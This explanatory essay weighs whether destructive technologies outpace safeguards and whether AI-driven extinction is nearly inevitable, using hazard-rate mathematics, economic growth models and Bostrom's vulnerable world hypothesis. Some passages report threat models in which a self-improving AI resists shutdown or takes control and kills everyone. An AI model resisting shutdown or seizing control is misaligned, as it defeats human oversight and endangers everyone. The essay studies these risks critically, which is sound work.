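# Do destructive technologies outpace their safeguards, and does that make human extinction from AI nearly inevitable?

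## The argument and what "outpace" can mean

People have long worried that humanity gets better at destroying things faster than it gets better at preventing destruction. A safeguard here means anything that makes a dangerous technology less likely to cause catastrophe, such as a lock on a warhead, a vaccine, a treaty, an inspectorate or a research result. If safeguards arrive late and the technology keeps advancing, the danger grows. Some writers now apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI) and conclude that the companies and states racing to build more capable systems will almost inevitably cause human extinction.

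Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have developed means of destruction faster than safeguards against them.
2. The same holds for AI: its power to do harm grows faster than anyone's ability to prevent that harm.
3. Competition between companies and between states stops anyone from waiting until the safeguards are ready.
4. Therefore advanced AI will almost inevitably end in human extinction.

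*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, gives the most uncompromising version of the argument from competition. A. Nobody argues that safeguards reduce performance, so companies that keep them lose ground to those that drop them. A government that slows down expects its rivals to carry on in secret, so no worldwide ban can hold. In this account, an AI system able to improve itself would then change its own goals and resist shutdown, because it could achieve nothing once switched off. A. Nobody calls this "the deterministic unfolding of cause and effect". *Driven to Extinction*, a longer work that shares much of the essay's wording, describes the loss of human control as a "near-inevitable consequence" of forces already in motion.

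Other people who expect extinction think competition could be overcome. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not step in to halt development. That forecast makes sense only if governments could choose to step in, whereas A. Nobody leaves them no alternative.

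Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises imply that people will build powerful AI before they know how to make it safe. The argument also needs the claim that such a system would very probably kill everyone and would not first cause a smaller disaster from which people learn. "Almost inevitably" means a probability close to one, and someone could accept every premise and still put the chance of extinction at 10 percent.

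Different evidence bears on each step. The record of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons tests the historical premise. Evidence on the premise about AI comes from controlled tests of AI systems and their safeguards, and from real incidents and how fast defenders responded. Models of technological races and figures on the pace of safety research bear on the claim about competition. The last step depends on the mathematics of surviving a continuing danger, what happens when destructive inventions become widely available, arguments about what very capable AI would do, and expert forecasts. The pattern could hold for weapons but not for AI, and even if it does hold for AI, extinction could still be far from certain.

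### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives two examples that leave people alive: a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. A disaster that killed billions but allowed an eventual recovery would not count. This matters because the argument concludes with extinction, while many published probabilities cover all existential catastrophes. A. Nobody mixes the two in the essay itself, allowing that a benevolent AI might take complete control of humanity instead of destroying it, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

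A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Ord puts existential risk at roughly one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the present one, and offers both as best guesses open to revision. Spread evenly over the years, those guesses amount to hazard rates of about 0.01 percent and 0.18 percent a year. Whether catastrophe eventually becomes certain depends on how the hazard rate changes over time.

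Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means one far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. Exact definitions vary slightly. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, counts a system as AGI if it can rapidly learn to do at least as well as an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Race to AGI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humanity's collective intelligence, which is much harder than surpassing any one person.

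A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It is only one of several safeguards that AI would need. Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient and extraordinarily powerful system could still do enormous damage for a doomsday cult.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed that machines, buildings and other material things usually change before the laws, customs and institutions that fit people to them. He called this delay cultural lag. His main case was industrial accidents in the United States. He estimated that injuries were common enough to justify workers' compensation laws by 1850 to 1870, but the states passed most of those laws only around 1915, roughly half a century late. One cause, he argued, was that the group that needs a change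 is often not the group that has to make it. Workers bore the injuries, but society as a whole had to pass the laws.

Ogburn described a delay, which is weaker than a gap that widens forever, though a constant delay can produce a widening gap. Suppose destructive power doubles every ten years and safeguards always trail by twenty. The safeguards are then always adequate to a quarter of the current power, and the uncovered three quarters double every ten years. Unlike extinction, the harms in Ogburn's cases could be followed by correction. Many thousands of workers died during the lag in compensation law before the states corrected the fault.

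Atomic weapons made the delay itself look dangerous. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), John von Neumann, a mathematician and member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that faster machines had done little to shorten the time that large operations took, because human habits and reaction times mostly determined it. Instead, they had widened the area that a single operation affected. As long as there was room to expand, expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created. By the middle of the twentieth century, that area had reached the size of the earth, leaving no room to expand.

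He wrote that offensive weapons in war now "stultify all plausible defensive time scales", meaning that even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a conflict before the other side could devise a countermeasure. This claim is narrower than the slogan that destruction outpaces protection, because it concerns speed of response, and a defence that is possible may still come too late.

Von Neumann also anticipated the premise about competition. He thought bans on particular technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked to separate, and because breaking a ban would bring a military advantage. He thought only a worldwide authority could enforce a ban, and that a world able to create one would already have solved the problem. Yet he did not predict extinction. He saw "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" as the remaining safeguard, and took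 most hope from the thought that humanity had come through similar tests before. That precedent is weak grounds for hope, since no earlier human invention had put the whole species at risk.

In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) emphasised that humans are the first species on Earth to become able to wipe themselves out, and that the same technology has enabled them to travel to other planets. He imagined this sequence repeating on many worlds, with some civilisations limiting what they may do and surviving a "time of perils" while others perish. The phrase now refers to the view that existential risk is high but will become very low if humanity gets through the present period.

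Ord argues that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself, while its wisdom "lags dangerously behind". He expects the risk to rise with each century that the gap keeps growing. He calls this unsustainable because, within a small number of centuries, people will either reduce the risk or destroy themselves. But he denies that extinction is the inevitable result of scientific progress, or even the most likely one. He reasons that humans cause the greatest risks and so can reduce them, and he thinks humanity will probably survive.

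Ogburn's kind of lag threatens survival only if nobody gets a second try. According to Stanford Magazine's *Wisdom Gap* (2012), a short text from the website nuclearrisk.org, people could wait for direct evidence of their mistakes before correcting them for 99.9 percent of human existence, because even horrible mistakes did not endanger the species. Waiting is now unsafe despite that long record.

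Von Neumann, Sagan and Ord each accepted some version of the claim that destructive technologies outpace their safeguards, but none of them thought extinction was close to certain. That conclusion depends on the added premises about AI and competition.

### Three readings of "outpace"

One could measure at least three quantities to check whether destruction outpaces safeguards, and they can move in opposite directions.

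One is peak damage, the most harm a single use of a technology can do. The pattern is easiest to argue for here. Ord notes that the Hiroshima bomb did as much damage as thousands of conventional bombs, and that within a few years a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War.

Another is access, meaning the money and skill a user needs. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop or acquire weapons that would kill nearly everyone. Nielsen judges that developing such weapons is probably far easier today. He calls the extreme case a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. No such recipe is known today.

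The third quantity is yearly risk, or hazard rate, which is the overall chance of catastrophe per year after accounting for safeguards. It is the only one of the three that directly measures how likely people are to survive.

A made-up example shows how much these can differ. In it, a catastrophe is any event that kills at least a million people, and a weapon's yearly hazard rate is the product of three numbers: how many groups can make it, the chance that each group uses it or lets it escape in a given year, and the share of those events that safeguards fail to stop. The weapon then becomes a thousand times deadlier, while governments restrict the materials and improve detection. The last column shows the deadlier weapon after someone finds a cheap way to make it.

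| | Early weapon | Deadlier weapon, tight controls | Deadlier weapon, cheap recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deaths from one use | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Groups able to make it | 200 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Chance per group per year of use or escape | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share that safeguards fail to stop | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Hazard rate per year | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

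The controlled weapon has a thousand times the peak damage of the early one, but one-fiftieth of the yearly risk. The cheap weapon has the same peak damage as the controlled one, but a hundred times the yearly risk. That increase comes entirely from wider access, since the safeguards work equally well in both cases.

The expected death toll has risen, however, even though a catastrophe has become much rarer. If every successful use kills as many people as it can, the early weapon kills an average of 100,000 people a year and the controlled one kills 2 million, twenty times as many. Two people could therefore look at the same history, calculate correctly, and still disagree about whether safeguards had kept up, because one measured how often catastrophes happen and the other measured expected deaths.

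However many groups have a technology, the yearly chance of extinction from a single use is zero until its peak damage is enough to kill everyone. After that, access and safeguards determine the chance. A thousandfold rise in explosive power can therefore matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on where it starts, so figures on explosive power cannot establish the argument's conclusion by themselves. Von Neumann's point about speed bears on safeguards, which stop a smaller share of attacks if those attacks unfold faster than defenders can respond.

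The same rise in power can also lead societies to protect themselves better. Nielsen worries about small groups, but he also notes that over the last four centuries science and technology gave individuals far more power while violence between people gradually declined. He thinks this happened because societies have been good at increasing what he calls the supply of safety, through shared norms, institutions and coordination. This history is evidence against the idea that safeguards always lose, but it is much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Murder can become steadily less common while a small yearly chance of something far worse increases, and that increase would not show up in murder statistics.

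All three quantities also depend on circumstances outside the technology itself. Nielsen uses the example of a pathogen to show that whether a technology proves ruinous depends partly on the conditions it meets, since the same pathogen may devastate one population but do little in another that already has immunity. Nielsen also uses long-range missiles to show that the order in which people develop technologies matters, because the missiles' effects depend on whether an effective shield exists before they spread.

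These measures must be applied to AI with care because it could change all of them at once. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up science in general, including the discovery of dangerous recipes in biology, physics and other fields, which would increase peak damage and widen access in those fields. He also thinks a superintelligent system may itself become the threat. In the example above, the number of groups able to cause a catastrophe would then have to include AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, and controls on who may buy the materials would not stop a system that already had them.

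## When rising danger makes catastrophe certain

To work out how likely humanity is to survive, one has to add up the hazard rate over all the years in question. The total is the cumulative risk, H. The probability of reaching date t without a catastrophe is e to the power of minus H:

S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds

In this formula, δ(s) is the hazard rate at time s, and the integral is the area under the hazard curve up to date t. The exponential replaces multiplying together each year's chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, which is about 90.5 percent, and e to the power of minus 0.1 gives the same figure.

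A constant 0.1 percent annual risk of catastrophe gives a risk of about 9.5 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000, and over longer periods it approaches zero.

Now suppose the hazard starts ten times higher, at 1 percent a year, but halves every 50 years. The cumulative hazard never rises above 0.72, so the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 49 percent. A society facing this falling hazard is less likely to have survived than one with the constant hazard for roughly the first seven centuries, and more likely after that.

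In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner start from the general form of this result, which is that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite. Roughly, the world must be on course to become ever safer. They leave out natural catastrophes such as asteroid strikes, which are far rarer, so surviving "for ever" means surviving everything people might do to themselves.

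A hazard that falls towards zero can still make catastrophe certain eventually if it falls too slowly. For example, a hazard that starts at 1 percent a year and equals 1/(100 + t) after t years halves in a century and drops to a tenth of its starting level in nine centuries. The chance of surviving t years is then 100/(100 + t), which approaches zero as t grows. It is 50 percent after a century, 10 percent after 900 years and 1 percent after 9,900 years.

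### Danger and safeguards in one formula

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple example that separates the danger from the safeguards. The hazard rate is A(t) multiplied by x(t), where A is the danger that technology creates and x reflects policies and tools that become more protective over time:

A(t) = (1 + t)^k, x(t) = (1 + t)^(−2)

The safeguards improve on a fixed timetable, and k sets how fast the danger grows. Multiplying the two gives a hazard rate of (1 + t)^(k − 2). If k is above 2, the danger outgrows the safeguards and the hazard rate rises forever. If k is exactly 2, the safeguards keep pace and the hazard rate is constant. If k is below 2, the safeguards improve faster than the danger grows, so the hazard rate falls every year.

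Survival is possible only when k is below 1, because the cumulative risk then approaches a finite limit, 1/(1 − k). At k = 1, the cumulative risk equals the natural logarithm of 1 + t, which grows very slowly but without limit. Catastrophe is therefore certain for every k from 1 to 2, even though the safeguards keep up with the danger or gain on it.

The table shows the chance of surviving for each length of time. Here t is in centuries, and the formula is scaled so that the hazard always starts at 0.1 percent a year.

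| k | Hazard rate | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls fast enough | 87% | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| 1 | Falls too slowly | 79% | 63% | 40% | 0 |
| 1.5 | Falls too slowly | 63% | 16% | Under 0.01% | 0 |
| 2 | Constant | 37% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0 |
| 2.5 | Rises | 9% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0 |

The old argument is right that catastrophe is certain if destruction permanently outpaces safeguards, in the sense that the hazard rate never stops rising. But catastrophe can be certain even without permanent outpacing, as the rows for 1, 1.5 and 2 show, so evidence that safeguards are catching up would not by itself establish that humanity can last.

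Destructive technologies can outpace safeguards for a time without making catastrophe certain. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, doubles every 50 years for a century to reach 0.4 percent, and then halves every 50 years. The hazard summed over all time is about 0.5, which gives about a 60 percent chance that catastrophe never happens. Someone living at the end of that century would have a record of only rising danger, and could not tell from it whether the danger would keep rising or begin to fall.

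The eventual certainty of extinction also does not imply a date. Extinction is as certain in the row for k = 1 as in the row for k = 2.5, yet with k = 1 the odds of surviving ten thousand years are better than even. With a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the average wait is a thousand years, and with one of 0.0001 percent it is a million. A forecast about AI in the coming decades therefore has to be based on how high the hazard is in those decades.

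No one knows which row describes the real world, either. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance that the hazard will fall as in the row for 0.5, and a 50 percent chance that it will rise as in the row for 2.5, should put the chance of surviving forever at 41 percent. They should be nearly sure of eventual extinction only if they are nearly sure that the hazard will never fall fast enough to leave a good chance of survival.

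In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, x depends on calendar time, so speeding up technology does not bring the safeguards forward. An acceleration that raises k from just below 1 to just above it reduces the chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero. Of the cases they consider, this one is closest to the complaint that destruction outpaces protection, and it depends on the assumption that safeguards take the same amount of time however fast other technology advances.

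### State risk and transition risk

Without that assumption, faster progress can make survival more likely. Whether it does depends on where the risk comes from.

State risk builds up for as long as a technology exists. For example, each further year with a stock of nuclear weapons brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes with each step to a new technology, however long the step takes, as when scientists run an experiment that nobody has tried before. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and applies the same mathematics to an AI laboratory. Gan explains that spreading the same progress over more months adds months of state risk but leaves transition risk unchanged. During a complete pause, transition risk stops but state risk keeps accumulating.

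In a simple example, ten technological steps separate the present from a safe world. Each level of technology carries a state risk of 0.001 a year, and each step adds a one-off transition risk of 0.01. If every step takes 20 years, the state risk adds up to 0.2 and the transition risk to 0.1, so the chance of getting through is 74 percent. Taking the steps twice as fast raises the chance to 82 percent, and taking them at half the speed lowers it to 61 percent. No speed can raise it above about 90 percent, because going faster reduces only the state risk.

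Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove the point about state risk for any technology path on which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. They add up the risk by level instead of by year. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, and faster progress shortens that time. Acceleration therefore lowers the cumulative risk if it was finite. If it was infinite, catastrophe was already certain and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one can sometimes make the total finite.

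People living through the period can easily misread this result, because acceleration can raise the hazard in the short run by bringing dangerous technologies sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger may well have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and other hazards again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. Stopping progress permanently is even worse in this model, because the hazard stays at its present level forever and the cumulative risk is therefore infinite.

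Even so, stopping can delay catastrophe for a long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that where catastrophe is unavoidable, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy. A society that halts at a hazard of 0.01 percent a year would last ten thousand years on average, while one that accelerates to a permanent hazard of 1 percent a year would last a hundred. Someone who cares about the next few centuries and someone who cares only about surviving for ever could reasonably disagree about which is better.

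The standard model of pure transition risk is the "Russian roulette" theory of economic growth, which the economist Charles Jones (2010) set out in a draft of *Life and Growth*. In this model, nearly all new ideas are beneficial and make people richer, but each carries a tiny chance of causing massive loss of life. Jones asks whether a society would keep making discoveries forever or eventually decide it was rich enough and stop.

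The answer depends on γ, which economists use to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last and well-being approaches a ceiling, while below 1 each doubling adds more than the last.

In the simplest version of the model, each generation picks its own rate of growth, and faster growth brings a higher risk of death. With γ at one half and the risk parameter at one tenth, Jones calculates that every generation chooses to become five times as rich as the one before, with a 33 percent chance of death. Each generation accepts this risk because the extra wealth seems worth it. If that is a chance of everyone dying together, humanity has less than a 2 percent chance of surviving ten generations, and catastrophe comes eventually with probability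 one.

With γ at 1 or more, people prefer extra years in which to enjoy what they have. Growth slows to a halt, the risk disappears, and if the society has survived until then, it lasts forever. With γ at 2 and the same risk parameter, growth ends when consumption reaches eleven times the level at which life is barely worth living. The abstract of the version Jones published in 2016 keeps the main conclusion that the best rate of growth may be far below what is feasible, and in some cases zero.

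In this model, the speed at which the society reaches its stopping point doesn't affect its chances of survival, because doubling the speed of discovery doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more general version, transition hazard rises with the speed of development raised to a power, ζ, and Jones's models are the special case where ζ equals 1. Faster development raises the total risk when ζ is above 1 and lowers it when ζ is below 1. A ζ above 1 means that dangerous experiments are worse when people run them at the same time than one after another.

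If transition risk is the only kind, stopping is always safest. Jones's society survives because it can stop, but the premise about competition is that companies and states cannot. If that premise holds, they have to take all the remaining steps, and the chance of survival depends on how many steps there are and how dangerous each one is.

The real world probably contains both kinds of risk. In the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that the rate of growth with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth also improves the chance of survival. However, according to a passage of the revision reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, there may be a finite safest speed if transition hazard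 rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, although that speed stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

The ten-step example has such a speed if the state hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year but the risk of each step, 1 percent at 20 years a step, doubles whenever people take the step twice as fast. The safest pace is then about 14 years a step, which gives a 75 percent chance of getting through. At either 5 or 40 years a step, the chance is 64 percent. So we can know that some growth is safer than none without knowing whether the present pace is too fast or too slow.

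### Whether a richer world buys more safety

None of this explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has raised the hazard until now, expecting the trend to reverse without a reason is blind hope. Their reason is that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety.

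Aschenbrenner proposed the idea in a 2020 draft, which compared it to the environmental Kuznets curve. That hypothesis holds that pollution rises as a country develops, then falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air. In an existential risk Kuznets curve, the hazard rate would likewise rise while societies are poor and accept dangerous technologies unchecked, then fall once they are rich enough to restrain them.

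In the 2024 model, a single planner decides for the whole of civilisation. Technology, A, grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people could consume. The planner chooses x, the share of this that they actually do consume, and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The exponents α and β are elasticities. A 1 percent advance in technology raises the hazard by about α percent, and a 1 percent cut in the share consumed lowers it by about β percent. The constant δ̄ only sets the scale of the hazard. Because α is positive, advances in technology alone always make the world more dangerous.

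Humanity's survival depends on two conditions. One is that β must be greater than α. If people hold their consumption constant and put every gain from new technology into safety, the hazard changes in proportion to A^(α − β), which falls only if β is larger. Otherwise, humanity can survive only if consumption falls towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

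The other condition is that γ must be greater than 1, which means extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. The planner then gives up more and more consumption, and in the long run the hazard falls by a steady percentage each year, so the cumulative risk is finite. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the cumulative risk finite, as in the example of the hazard that halved after a century. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant positive level. Catastrophe is certain in both cases, even if the planner makes the best possible choice by their own values.

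Trammell and Aschenbrenner run a simulation with γ at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2 and technology growing at 2 percent a year. It begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and they choose the remaining settings to make the hazard about 0.1 percent a year now. The hazard rises for roughly another 25 years to a little under 0.2 percent a year and then declines. The chance of surviving forever from now is about 65 percent. They picked several of these values to match published estimates or to make the graph clear, so the 65 percent illustrates how the model behaves and is not a forecast.

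With these settings, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 170 years. To achieve this, the share of potential consumption that people keep for themselves has to shrink by 1.2 percent a year, halving about every 58 years, without end. People still get richer, because technology grows faster than the share shrinks, but safety eventually uses up nearly everything they could otherwise consume.

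Actual spending is nowhere near that path. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this greatly understates the sacrifice, since it leaves out what people forgo because of regulation and what they spend on preventing smaller disasters. They also note that nobody tried to reduce existential risk three hundred years ago, because hardly anyone had the concept. The share has risen since then, but that is weak evidence that it will keep rising for as long as the model requires.

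In this model, slow growth can be fatal. If technology grew only as a power of time, the exponent k would have to exceed 5 for survival to be possible under the simulation's settings, whereas in the earlier example it had to be below 1. The difference comes entirely from the safeguards, which arrived on a fixed timetable in the earlier example but here depend on how rich people are. Most of the dispute about whether to speed up or slow down technology depends on which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

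The benefit of acceleration is small even on the favourable assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. For transition risk, they find that speed helps in more cases when policy responds well, because a planner facing several risky developments at once has more reason to take precautions. This effect is strongest for precautions that cover many projects together, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, and is absent for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

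### The dispute over the time of perils

If the Kuznets curve is real, the present is a time of perils in Sagan's sense, and the danger will pass. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, David Thorstad (2022) questioned whether anyone had given good reasons to believe this. He develops the objection in *High risk, low reward*.

Thorstad points out that people who think existential risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs a separate argument, and the fall has to be early and very large. At a risk of 20 percent a century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries, an 11 percent chance of surviving ten and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. He compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance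 of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, the person still has a good deal to look forward to, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die before it ends.

In Thorstad's version of the hypothesis, the risk after the perils is low but constant, so catastrophe is still eventually certain. But at a risk of 0.01 percent a century, it would take a million years on average, and hardly anyone worried about extinction would consider that outcome a failure.

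*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons for expecting risk to fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of why it should or how much safer that would make it. He takes global unity as an example. Two countries each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, so a world government would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either of them. For a country with only 5 percent, the factor would be twenty, and he thinks risk would have to fall by far more than that. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 for the next century. Thorstad also doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take control of Earth.

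Ord considers the argument from wealth among the best available but raises several problems with it. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, consumption drives the risk, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology itself. Safety research can also create new dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks military and mining uses would make this the more likely outcome. The result also depends on somebody allocating resources well. Safety benefits every country, so each would prefer to let others pay for it, and politicians facing an election have little reason to spend money on benefits in the distant future.

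In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept Thorstad's complaint about the earlier literature, describing the time-of-perils claim as "defended surprisingly little, for its importance!" In the 2024 paper, they reply that his criticism concerned an older draft and that the new model withstands it. They are right on his main technical point, since the hazard in the new model rises directly with technology. The worry about dangerous safety research is harder to dismiss. They assume that β exceeds α, meaning that sacrifice can always reduce the hazard faster than technology raises it. If safety technologies were dangerous enough themselves, this assumption would fail, and catastrophe would be unavoidable in their model too.

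The model's weakest assumption is that the planner is competent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could shrink or reverse the benefits of growth, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that the response to existential risk is far from the best, even for people who care little about the distant future. They maintain that slower growth would be safer only if policy failed severely and for a long time. Such a failure is easy to imagine. In an online discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. The model cannot test the premise about competition because its single planner acts for all humanity and has no rivals.

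Experience with other dangers gives the wealth argument some support. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) judges that economic models in which societies increasingly put safety before growth fit the data reasonably well. Climate change supports the argument less. Thorstad notes that even rich countries are widely expected to cut emissions too slowly to avoid serious harm, though perhaps quickly enough to avoid the most extreme warming. In both cases people can see the damage and respond while it is happening, but they may not have that chance in an existential catastrophe.

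### When people no longer set the policy

Every version of the Kuznets curve also requires people to stay in charge long enough to become rich and cautious. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) consider what happens if people lose control to transformative AI, which they define as AI that can, without help, do every economically valuable task better than humans. They expect such systems to take over the most important decisions, because companies that insist on slower human judgement will lose to those that do not. They also expect this change to be irreversible.

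In the best of their scenarios, the AI shares humanity's interests and creates vast wealth. In others, it kills everyone, either immediately or after it gains some new ability. They also consider a case in which the risk of extinction rises as consumption grows, until a random event causes extinction. Ordinarily, people would spend more on safety as they grew richer and the risk rose. But if the AI's values are locked in before the danger becomes serious, that extra spending may never happen, and x in the earlier model stays wherever the AI sets it.

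Faster economic growth would then bring catastrophe sooner. Growiec and Prettner think that a fully automated economy could grow almost as quickly as computing power accumulates, which has historically been 20 to 30 percent a year. If, for illustration, the hazard is proportional to the size of the economy and starts at 0.01 percent a year, the chance of survival falls to one half in about 250 years with 2 percent growth, and in about 30 years with 25 percent growth. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases, but it is likely within the lifetime of most people now living only at the faster rate.

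These scenarios describe what would follow from a takeover but do not establish how likely one is. Growiec and Prettner use them to ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to avoid the danger. They find that the planner would pay a large amount even if the probability is low, and may prefer not to build transformative AI if the risk cannot be eliminated. The main exception is when well-being can grow without a ceiling, because a small chance of limitless riches can then outweigh the risk of extinction. They conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with the competent planner on whom the Kuznets curve depends.

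A takeover that killed everyone at once would be a transition risk, and the mathematics of accumulation is of little use for assessing it. A single step with a 10 percent chance of extinction adds about 0.105 to the cumulative risk only once. If nothing else threatens humanity, its chance of surviving a million years is 90 percent, the same as its chance of surviving a century.

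## Inventions that destroy by default, wide access, and the lifetime of civilisations

A hazard rate measures a danger without identifying its source. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) looks for that source in inventions themselves. Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

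Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

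Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the US government had shut physics departments, students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated batteries and banned glass. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance, and anyone who has the materials is summarily executed. In his pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

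Nobody in 1933 could have known which of these worlds they lived in. The scarcity of bomb material has been one of the most important safeguards against nuclear weapons, and it came from physics rather than design. Nothing guarantees a similar obstacle for the next invention.

### The condition in the hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

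That condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent almost every act that nearly everyone opposes. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, so a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

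The hypothesis therefore predicts devastation only if the world keeps inventing and keeps all three features. Bostrom says the hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. He thinks whether it is true is an open question, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He also sets the bar for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15 percent of the world's people or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 percent is 1.2 billion deaths. Proving the main version of his hypothesis would therefore show nothing about extinction. He defines a separate version for existential catastrophe but does not rely on it.

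Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Bostrom's label | What makes the technology ruinous | Example | What might prevent devastation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt in advance |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed | Agreements that bind even the strongest states |
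| Type-2b | Many people gain from doing slight damage that adds up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than scientists expect | Worldwide rules, which governments can enforce after the fact |
| Type-0 | Even cooperative, well-meaning people overlook a hidden risk | A physics experiment that starts to convert the planet into a different form of matter | More caution and better risk assessment |

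The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a disease that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group anywhere would have to succeed.

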